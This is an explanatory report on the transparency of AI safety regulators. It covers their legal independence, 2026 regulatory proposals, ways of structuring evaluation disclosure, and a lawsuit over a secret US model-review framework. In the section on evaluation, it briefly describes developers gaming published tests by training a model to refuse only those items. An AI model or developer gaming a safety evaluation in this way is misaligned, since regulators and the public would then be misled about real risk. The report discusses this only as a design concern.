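# Transparency of independent AI safety regulators: should they publish their evaluation methods and reasons?

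## What an independent AI safety regulator is

An independent AI safety regulator is a public body that judges whether powerful AI systems are safe enough to release or keep running. The law protects its decisions, budget and leaders from direct political control and from the companies it oversees. As of December 2026, no government appears to have one. Several governments run bodies that test AI systems, and legislators, scholars and company executives proposed new ones in 2026, but none of these has all these protections. How much such a regulator should publish about its tests and reasoning is therefore still a design question. It matters because protecting a regulator from politicians weakens one of the usual ways to correct its mistakes, and publication is the substitute usually proposed.

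### Evaluation, transparency and accountability

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a chatbot would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Its staff write 200 questions, put them to the chatbot, ask biologists to mark the answers, and treat any score above 60% as too risky for release without extra safeguards. Each question is a *test item*. The 60% cutoff is one of the *criteria*, the stated thresholds used to turn a result into a decision. The *evaluation method* is everything another team would need to repeat the exercise: the criteria, the procedure, the items, the scoring rules and the analysis. The regulator's *reasons* are its written account of how it reached its decision from the evidence, including its doubts and any dissent among its members.

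A developer that saw the 200 questions in advance could train its chatbot to refuse those and little else. This would be *gaming*, which means improving a test result without improving what the test is meant to measure. Regulators can guard against it with *held-out items*, which they keep secret. Even without gaming, a score is only a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the *safety outcome*, which is whether anyone comes to harm.

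*Transparency* means that people outside the regulator can see its methods and reasons. The degree varies, since a regulator can show a document to the public, to the developer under test, or only to officials with security clearance. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines *accountability* as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A regulator's forum might be a parliamentary committee, a court or a public auditor. A regulator that publishes its methods is transparent but not accountable if nobody with authority reads them. It can also be accountable to a committee that controls its budget while explaining itself only in private, so that the public learns nothing.

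### Four parts of independence

To assess a regulator's independence, lawyers usually look first at who picks its leaders, how long they serve, and on what grounds someone can dismiss them. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the standard American example of strong protection. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the President may remove one only "for cause", as the US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) sets out.

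A minister who cannot dismiss a regulator's chair may still be able to control the regulator through its budget, for example by cutting funding for its laboratories. The Federal Reserve is protected from this too, because Congress does not control its budget.

A body without legal powers can look independent because its leaders and funding are secure, yet depend on AI companies for everything it sees. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies now grant access to the most capable AI systems at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. They argue that an evaluator working this way can evaluate only what a company lets it see. Nguyen has advised on AI from inside the National Security Agency, and Tabassi from inside the federal standards institute.

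The remaining part of independence is distance from industry, which depends on who pays the evaluators and where they worked before. Credit rating before 2008 is a cautionary example, because the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. AI regulators also face a shortage of evaluators, since most people who can competently test frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

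A regulator can be highly independent in one respect and much less so in another. The Federal Reserve is the best-protected agency in Washington, but it is not especially independent of the industry it regulates, because commercial banks own its 12 regional banks and representatives of those regional banks help set its policies.

### The bodies that exist

The UK AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff answer to a minister, and its funding comes through the department. It has no power to compel access to a model, so it relies on developers to grant it voluntarily. If its testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer, tell ministers or publish their findings, but the developer decides whether to release the model.

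Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. It too relies on voluntary agreements and can only advise.

The US government does more in practice than its formal rules suggest, however. Executive Order 14409 set up a formally voluntary review of frontier models before release. In August, five Democratic senators sent a letter complaining of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards for judging a model's national security risk (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring official approval before any release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, American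 developers already face something close to a licensing requirement, but no statute sets its criteria.

Only the EU AI Office belongs to an institution that can legally bind a company. The Office is part of the European Commission, and the EU's AI Act gives the Commission power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, require changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers apply from August 2026. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which gives the Office some independence from those governments. No comparable rule protects it from the Commission's own leadership, which is also responsible for trade and industrial policy.

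| Body | Who controls its leaders | Source of money | Power over companies | Tie to industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government minister | Department's budget | None; it advises | Needs developers' consent for access |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department | Federal budget | None; it advises | Needs developers' consent for access |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Binding, through the Commission | Can obtain access by law |
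| US Federal Reserve (for comparison) | Governors with 14-year terms, removable only for cause | Outside congressional control | Binding, over banks | Commercial banks own its regional banks |

All three AI bodies publish something about their work, in varying detail, but none has the Federal Reserve's protections.

### The Supreme Court's ruling on removal

For ninety years, the standard independent regulator in American law was a board whose members served fixed terms and whom the President could dismiss only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". This design rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that protecting FTC commissioners from dismissal in this way violates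 the separation of powers, and it overruled what remained of *Humphrey's*.

The dispute began in March 2025, when President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution places the executive power in one President, that officers who wield it do so on his behalf, and that he must therefore be able to remove them at will. Roberts found that the FTC wields executive power when it makes rules with the force of law, enforces them through in-house proceedings, and sues companies in federal court. An AI regulator that set binding safety rules, penalised developers or took them to court would be doing the same things.

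Roberts also disputed the claim that commissions of this kind stand above politics. He wrote that they are insulated from the President but not from politics, and that they often just become more responsive to Congress. This is a fair reason not to equate independence with protection from removal, but it does not show that a regulator under direct presidential control would judge a model any better.

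The Court left some cases open in a part of the opinion that Justice Thomas declined to join, leaving it with five votes. Congress can create offices with no executive power, and the Court pointed to an older precedent that distinguished powers "of an investigative and informative nature" from the power to sue. In the same part, the Court did not decide the question of the Federal Reserve.

*Trump v. Cook*, which the Court decided five to four on the same day, addressed that question. President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud. The US Supreme Court refused to let the dismissal take effect while her lawsuit continues, on the narrow ground that she had not received proper notice or a chance to respond. The majority also said that the governors' protection is constitutional, based on history. The early Congresses chartered the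 First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and kept both out of the President's control because the founders feared even the suspicion of political meddling with money. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should get an exemption. An AI regulator has no comparable historical precedent. Someone could argue that public trust in safety judgements needs the same protection as trust in the currency, but the exception also rests on history, not just on the function an agency serves.

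The President can therefore probably dismiss the leaders of an American AI body at will if it can make rules, impose penalties or sue. If it only investigates and reports, Congress may be able to protect them, although the Court has not decided that. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the decision may also affect job protections for lower-level officials and civil servants, who in a testing body would include the scientists who run the evaluations.

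The Congressional Research Service lists other tools that Congress still has, including Senate confirmation of nominees, quorum rules that stop a board from acting with too few members, and supermajority voting rules that would force the President's appointees to win over someone from the other party. These tools can slow or paralyse an agency. The Court has also never questioned general rules on the procedure agencies must follow when they use their powers. A statutory duty to publish methods and reasons looks like such a rule, so Congress could probably impose transparency on an AI regulator even where it can no longer give the regulator's leaders secure tenure.

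The decision does not apply outside the United States. The UK Parliament, for example, could use an ordinary statute to give an AI regulator fixed terms, a protected budget and powers to compel, but it has not done so.

### The proposals of 2026

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the brokerage firms it oversees and supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of doing business in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan on the same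 template, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

A body like this is somewhat more independent of politicians but less independent of industry. FINRA addresses this with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues note a continuing worry about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest. They propose instead that only non-industry money pay for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean, that companies pay for shared testing equipment, and that public-interest institutions run the evaluations. They would also put funding and model access in the same multiyear agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. This is the most specific of the proposed remedies about access, but they do not say who would make a company sign.

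In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026), a Harvard law professor and former White House regulatory official, outlines an agency of perhaps five members. It could investigate, require periodic reports from companies, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He leaves licensing and company funding undecided. In principle he would make the commission independent to reduce political pressure, but after *Slaughter* he thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress has the authority to do so. As a fallback, he suggests that the President publicly promise to remove members only for cause. Courts could not enforce the promise, and it would constrain a President only as long as breaking it had consequences for him.

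Others want the state to set safety outcomes and license private firms, called "independent verification organisations", which would compete to certify developers against those outcomes. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball, who calls his version "private governance", compares it to bank supervision. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI systems less well than the laboratories do, and that rules fixed in advance go out of date. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that a California bill offering certified developers a shield from liability failed, Virginia ordered a study, and Connecticut passed a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers.

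Developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, so a strict verifier risks losing clients to a lenient one, much as credit-rating agencies do. AI Frontiers proposes requiring liability insurance instead, since an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. Supporters of licensed verifiers can reply that a government that grants licences can also revoke them. The government would then need enough skill and independence to notice when a verifier has become too lenient.

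### Where Congress stands in December 2026

Congress has not created any of these bodies. A Senate bill for an AI Safety Board failed to advance in September. Late that month, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed its own draft legislation.

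The election then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They do not yet agree on who should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper has asked for a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a similar panel in the House to protect their own committees' authority. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told reporters he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). President Trump could still veto any bill that Congress passes.

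The three leading bills are the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill under which private verifiers would review a large developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring. Trahan has since revised it, and her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes by the end of November. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three bills would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime, and would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR goes furthest, requiring a licence for every advanced model before release. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million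 a day for defying the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

These bills would create legal powers well beyond anything the United States has now, but they would do much less to insulate the regulator from political pressure, because it would sit inside the Commerce Department under a cabinet secretary whom the President can dismiss at any time. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, so the problem of companies choosing their own auditors may arise before any of the bills becomes law.

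## What a regulator can disclose

A statute requiring an AI regulator to be "transparent" would leave largely open what it must disclose. The regulator could publish its goals but not its tests, or its tests but not its members' votes. Central banks faced the same problem as more of them gained independence and the public wanted them to explain their decisions in return. Economists responded by splitting transparency into parts.

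### Five kinds of transparency

The economist Petra Geraats distinguished five kinds of transparency, one for each stage of a central bank's decision. Eijffinger and Geraats (2004), in *How Transparent Are Central Banks?*, define each kind and note that the scheme could also describe decision-making in general. Libich (2006) sums them up as what the central bank wants, what it knows, what it does internally, how it explains its decisions, and how it evaluates its actions.

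*Political transparency* is openness about objectives. A central bank states its goals, ranks them in case they conflict, sets a numerical target for the main one, and explains its legal relationship with the government. An AI regulator would state which harms it exists to prevent, how much risk it accepts, and how it weighs safety against the benefits of a product it might delay. The legislature would probably write much of this into law, as the British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target.

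*Economic transparency* means disclosing the data, economic models and forecasts behind a decision. The Bank of England even published the code for its model of the economy. The AI counterpart is the regulator's test data and its explanation of how test scores relate to real-world harm. The comparison is weakest here, because a developer can game a published test in a way that nobody can game an economy's inflation figure.

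*Procedural transparency* means disclosing how decision-makers reach their decisions. A central bank can publish its strategy, its meeting minutes and how each member voted. An AI regulator could do the same and also publish its rules for choosing which systems to test.

*Policy transparency* means announcing a decision promptly, explaining it, and indicating what is likely to come next. The Federal Reserve began announcing its decisions promptly only in 1994. An AI regulator would announce that it had cleared or blocked a system, give its reasons, and perhaps say what result would lead it to decide differently about the next version.

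*Operational transparency* concerns what happened after the decision. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, published a yearly discussion of its past forecast errors and how much its own policy had contributed to the outcome. An AI regulator would report whether developers installed the safeguards it ordered, and whether any system it cleared later caused harm that its tests had missed.

An institution can be open in one of these ways and closed in another. In 2001, the Bank of Japan published detailed minutes and individual votes but did not quantify its objective, while the Bank of Canada had a numerical inflation target but published neither minutes nor votes.

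In *Central Bank Transparency*, Geraats (2002) distinguishes disclosure's potential to reduce uncertainty from its potential to change incentives. A published safety threshold would do both, because the public would learn what the regulator considers too dangerous and developers would have a number to aim just below.

### The layers of an evaluation

Geraats's scheme puts all the evidence behind a decision into one category. An AI regulator needs finer categories, because a single evaluation contains both material that is harmless to publish and material that could help someone build a weapon.

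Another hypothetical biology test measures what beginners can do with a new model's help. The regulator recruits 200 adults with no laboratory training, gives a random half the model and the internet, and gives the others the internet alone. Everyone attempts the same 30 written planning tasks, and experts mark the answers without knowing who had the model. The regulator has decided in advance to block the release if the model raises the share of tasks completed by 10 percentage points or more.

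The group without the model completes 31% of the tasks and the group with it completes 39%, a gain of 8 points with a margin of error from 3 to 13. The regulator's board clears the model by four votes to one. The dissenter argues that the true gain could easily be above the limit. Two years later, a larger retest measures a gain of 12 points.

| Layer | In the invented test | What an outsider could check from this layer alone | Harm that publication could do |
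|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Block release at a gain of 10 points or more | Whether the limit is sensible and fits the law | Developers can aim just below it |
| Procedure | 200 beginners, two random groups, blind marking | Whether the design could detect a 10-point gain | May show how testers got past the model's safeguards |
| Test items | The 30 tasks | Whether the tasks resemble steps in a real attack | Developers can train for them; attackers get a syllabus |
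| Scoring rules | The marking guide and model answers | Whether markers reward the skills that matter | The correct answers may be dangerous instructions |
| Raw results | Every answer, mark and chat log | Whether the regulator calculated the gain correctly | Spreads the model's dangerous answers; may identify participants |
| Findings | A gain of 8 points, margin 3 to 13 | Whether the result is roughly in line with other studies | Tells attackers which model helps most |
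| Reasons | Four members accept the 8-point estimate; one objects to the margin | Whether the argument holds together | May reveal company secrets |
| Record of mistakes | The retest that found 12 points | How often the regulator errs, and in which direction | May point to weaknesses that remain in released models |

If the regulator announced only that the model had passed, outsiders wouldn't know how close the decision was. Publishing both the criteria and the findings would let anyone confirm that the board followed its own rule. Adding the reasons would reveal the dispute about the margin of error. The regulator could disclose all of this without publishing any of the tasks. But outsiders would still need the tasks to judge whether the test measured the right thing, which is the hardest part for them to take on trust.

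Each layer also contains more detail than its name suggests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They ask evaluators to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, because a score below a cutoff can be stronger or weaker evidence than a score above it. In their example, a score below 60% on an easy multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it, so more testing is needed. A regulator that published the 60% cutoff without this explanation would disclose only part of its criteria.

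The procedure includes basic details such as who took part. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a real counterpart to the invented test, an eight-week randomised trial in which 153 people attempted laboratory tasks that model the steps of making a virus. These novices had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, but half came from biological science fields. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a computer-based study, gave its written tasks to ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and its coding tasks to 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds. A regulator that reported a result for "novices" could mean any of these groups.

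Scoring rules become harder to describe when another AI system does the marking. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) recommends publishing the marking instructions, the AI judge's exact version and settings, and how much of the final score depends on the judge. It also recommends publishing how often rulings change when another developer's AI marks the same answers, and how often they change when the same judge marks them twice. In one of the conditions tested, marking the answers again with the same judge changed nearly as many rulings as switching to a different judge. Without these figures, an outsider could not tell whether a gap of a few points between two models was real.

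### Methods without results, and results without methods

AI testers often publish results without the methods that produced them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 reported results from public AI evaluations. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. These figures cover AI developers and outside evaluators in general, so they are not direct evidence of how a regulator would behave, but they suggest that a score alone is a poor basis for checking anyone's work.

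The trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much a method can change the meaning of a result. Of the participants who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, and a press release could fairly have said that AI gave no measurable help. The paper also reports that the researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A policymaker who saw the result without the method might be reassured, not knowing that the trial could easily have missed a sizeable effect.

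A regulator can also publish a method without the results. It might describe how it tests for dangerous biological capabilities but not how any particular model performed. Scientists could then criticise the test, but outsiders could not check whether the regulator had applied it consistently to different companies.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that a report can meet their reporting standard even if the evaluation it describes is badly flawed, as long as it gives outside reviewers enough information to notice the flaws.

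### The regulator's disclosures and the company's

Much of the current debate about AI transparency concerns what companies must reveal, rather than what regulators should. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues' *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to hire an independent auditor every year. Some companies have also made voluntary commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy of the time 90% for sharing its results with relevant parties but 50% for replication by others. The policy committed Anthropic to releasing key materials with sensitive information removed, but did not require anyone outside the company to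 repeat the tests.

Under these duties and promises, the public learns what a developer did, but not which evidence a regulator relied on, where it set its limit or why it rejected an objection. A regulator could receive every document a company has and publish nothing, or it could publish a full account of its own reasoning while keeping the company's trade secrets confidential. But when a regulator bases its decision on the company's own tests, it cannot fully explain the decision without describing those tests.

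### When to publish

Criteria are most useful to outsiders if the regulator publishes them before the test, because it then cannot quietly move the limit after seeing the score. Scientists do something similar when they pre-register a trial. Hong and colleagues registered theirs before participants began work, but changed some of the rules later. One task was to produce a harmless virus, and success originally required 100 billion copies of its genome per millilitre. After the laboratory work ended, the researchers lowered the requirement to 20 billion because participants had received only small volumes of the DNA they needed.

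The researchers made this change before they knew which participants had used AI, and they disclosed it in the paper. Otherwise, it could look like they had lowered the standard to get a better result. A regulator will sometimes have good reason to change its criteria too. If it has published the original version, outsiders can ask what changed and why. The drawback is that developers also see the criteria early.

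A regulator can publish its findings and reasons with its decision, but central banks often publish their reasons later. In their scoring scheme, Eijffinger and Geraats expect a central bank to announce a decision by the day it takes effect, but allow eight weeks for the minutes. Delay may do more harm in AI, where a developer could replace a model before the regulator explains why it cleared it. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators who work inside AI companies publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

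A regulator can disclose some material only years later. For example, it cannot report that it wrongly cleared a model until evidence of the mistake emerges. Other material becomes safer to publish over time, such as retired test items that developers no longer gain anything from seeing. But a task that describes how to make a virus more dangerous may be as risky to publish in ten years as it is today.

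### Who gets to see it

The regulator also has to decide who sees each layer: the public, the legislature, outside reviewers with security clearance, or the company under test. In the hypothetical biology test, the public might see the criteria, findings and reasons, while biologists with clearance examine the tasks and the marking guide. A legislative committee could question the dissenting board member in private. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar split for company reports, in which an independent body sees the sensitive details and contributes a public statement about them.

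The choice of reviewers affects how much weight such a statement deserves. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the trial by Hong and colleagues and approved publication. The board included a representative from each of two funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI. Nothing in the paper suggests that this influenced the decision, but a regulator that needed to show its independence from industry would still have reason to choose its reviewers differently.

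The company under test is the hardest audience to disclose to, because it needs enough information to fix a fault or contest a refusal but also has the strongest motive to game the next test. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators show the developer each report before publication and give it a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

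They describe four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They favour the detailed report, but acknowledge that developers may be more willing to host evaluators who publish less. This matters to today's British and American testing bodies, which rely on voluntary access. It would matter much less to a regulator that could compel access by law, because it would not have to offer confidentiality in return.

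## What government AI testers publish now

The UK AI Security Institute publishes software, methods and some of its results. The US government reviews powerful models before release under a voluntary framework, and has refused to publish even the seven-page document containing the rules. The EU has strong confidentiality rules and leaves most choices about publication to the Commission. The US case is the most informative because it reached a court, and officials had to put their reasons for secrecy in writing.

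### The American framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and for setting the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models cross that threshold.

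By the same deadline, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer would also help the government choose those partners, who would get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

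The order required only the benchmarking process to be classified. It therefore kept the test items and the threshold secret from the start, but did not require secrecy about the procedure. It also put an intelligence agency in charge of the measurements and gave only a consulting role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which routinely publishes its methods.

The government intervened in two releases before the framework was ready. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, the Commerce Department's export-control office sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June, and public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stopped worldwide within ninety minutes. The department relied on an export-control power that no one had used on access to an AI model before. It first restored Mythos 5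 only to trusted partners, whose names it did not publish, and then lifted the controls on 30 June. In late June, OpenAI also agreed to limit its newest models to partners vetted by the government. Developers invited to a voluntary review in August therefore already knew that the government could restrict access to a model by order.

On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. The official said it was not classified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials briefed a few invited companies on the framework and told them it would stay private. Semafor reported that they also planned a public event later that month to promote it.

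Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to the news site Axios. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) summarises their account. The table compares that account with the order, organised by the layers of an evaluation.

| Layer | What the public knows about the US framework |
|---|---|
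| Criteria | It reportedly covers closed-source models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but defines neither standard clearly. The cyber threshold is classified. |
| Procedure | The government gets up to 30 days of access. The model reportedly stays in a high-security environment with logged access, and the developer's own employees face restrictions on using it. Officials from several parts of the administration do the review. |
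| Test items and scoring rules | Nothing |
| Raw results and findings | Nothing, unless a developer volunteers something |
| Reasons | Nothing |
| Record of mistakes | Nothing |

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did say that his company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive". Astra is one of the most capable models in the world, but the public did not learn from his statement what the reviewers tested, what they found, or whether a model can fail.

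The government's specialist testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also become less open. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems no longer appeared. Two former officials said anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office.

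The Associated Press does not establish why publication stopped. The centre has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and has lost staff. It has had no permanent leader since a director resigned a few months into the job, and the previous director lasted only days. Staff shortages and political control could each partly explain why publication stopped, but outsiders cannot tell because the centre has given no public reason.

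### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents, subject to a list of exemptions. The group requested the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the reviews. It asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House announced in July. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

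The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Two of the other agencies did not answer in time. Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September and asked the court to order them to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month.

Protect Democracy argued that the matter was urgent because AI develops quickly. Companies release new frontier models every few weeks or months, and the group says the hidden rules are applied again with each release. If the documents came out after an ordinary lawsuit lasting a year or more, they would describe decisions about models that developers had already replaced.

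In mid-September, the US government released 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, received them from Protect Democracy and described them on 15 September in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance, but the pages showed that the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

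On the same day, a joint status report to the court narrowed the request to four categories of records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement that month between the government and Protect Democracy. But on 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote on behalf of all four agencies that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, and attached an index describing each one. Bot Mutiny, a small news site that examined the letter and index, gives the details in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

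| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security information, and the office wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage". Exemption 3 covers records that another statute keeps secret, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. The office also said it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release.

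The 132 pages and the 60 pages come from different searches. The September file is labelled as the first production from the Office of Science and Technology Policy alone, and it was released before the parties filed their narrower request. The October letter covers all four agencies but only the narrower request. Some pages may appear in both sets, but some messages in the October index date from after the September release. Neither release made the framework's text public.

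The government's position has weak points. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, and in August an official described the framework as unclassified. The government would have to show that someone has since classified the document correctly, or that the official was wrong. Exemption 5 is meant for communications inside government, so a judge might also ask how it can protect a text that officials went over with outside companies. The claim is stronger for the draft order, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers. But that draft is the only record the government identified as stating its legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, so the public still has no explanation of the source of that authority.

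In the index, the government justified withholding the names of the trusted partners by saying that it had derived them from confidential customer lists. This suggests that the government picks the organisations that get early access from among developers' existing customers.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

### The dispute over secrecy

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Its main critics accept this. Protect Democracy left the benchmarks out of its request. A group of 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to the President on 9 September asking him to publish the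 framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but conceded that he might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

The disagreement is therefore about the rules of the process, and the security argument is stronger for some rules than for others. Publishing a list of trusted partners would reveal to foreign intelligence services which organisations have early access to a model that is unusually good at hacking. Withholding all seven pages of the framework is harder to justify, because the order already disclosed the 30-day period and officials described the rest to companies. If a few paragraphs explain how the government guards the models, the government could redact them.

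The government may also have few settled methods to publish. The framework is short, and people briefed on it said it leaves its main terms vague. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Publishing an unfinished method could mislead developers into treating it as fixed, and officials may want room to change it as they learn. But if the framework contains so little detail, publishing it would do little to help an adversary. It would also show how much depends on the judgement of individual officials, which critics most want to know.

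Their main objection is that secret rules allow arbitrary decisions. "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify," Protect Democracy told the court. It added that companies excluded from the programme cannot know why, and that Congress had not seen the rules either. Withholding the rules from Congress is hard to justify on security grounds, since legislators regularly receive classified briefings. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". His institute signed the September letter along with Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, and Public Citizen, a consumer group, so people who want stricter regulation are not the only ones calling for publication.

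The critics also fear favouritism. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), Protect Democracy accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that placed limits on the use of their technology. It also complains that outsiders could not detect it if a developer received an easier review or a better choice of partners under the framework, though it has not shown that this has happened. Publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners would make favouritism somewhat easier to detect, even if the names stayed secret.

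Companies that attended the briefing may also have a commercial advantage. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials generally left smaller and open-source AI companies out of the discussions. The September letter warned of "regulatory capture", in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. Small developers of closed models are probably harmed most, because they may have to prepare for a review that their larger rivals already understand. The framework does not cover developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and run, but these developers still cannot see how the government hands out early access to their competitors' models.

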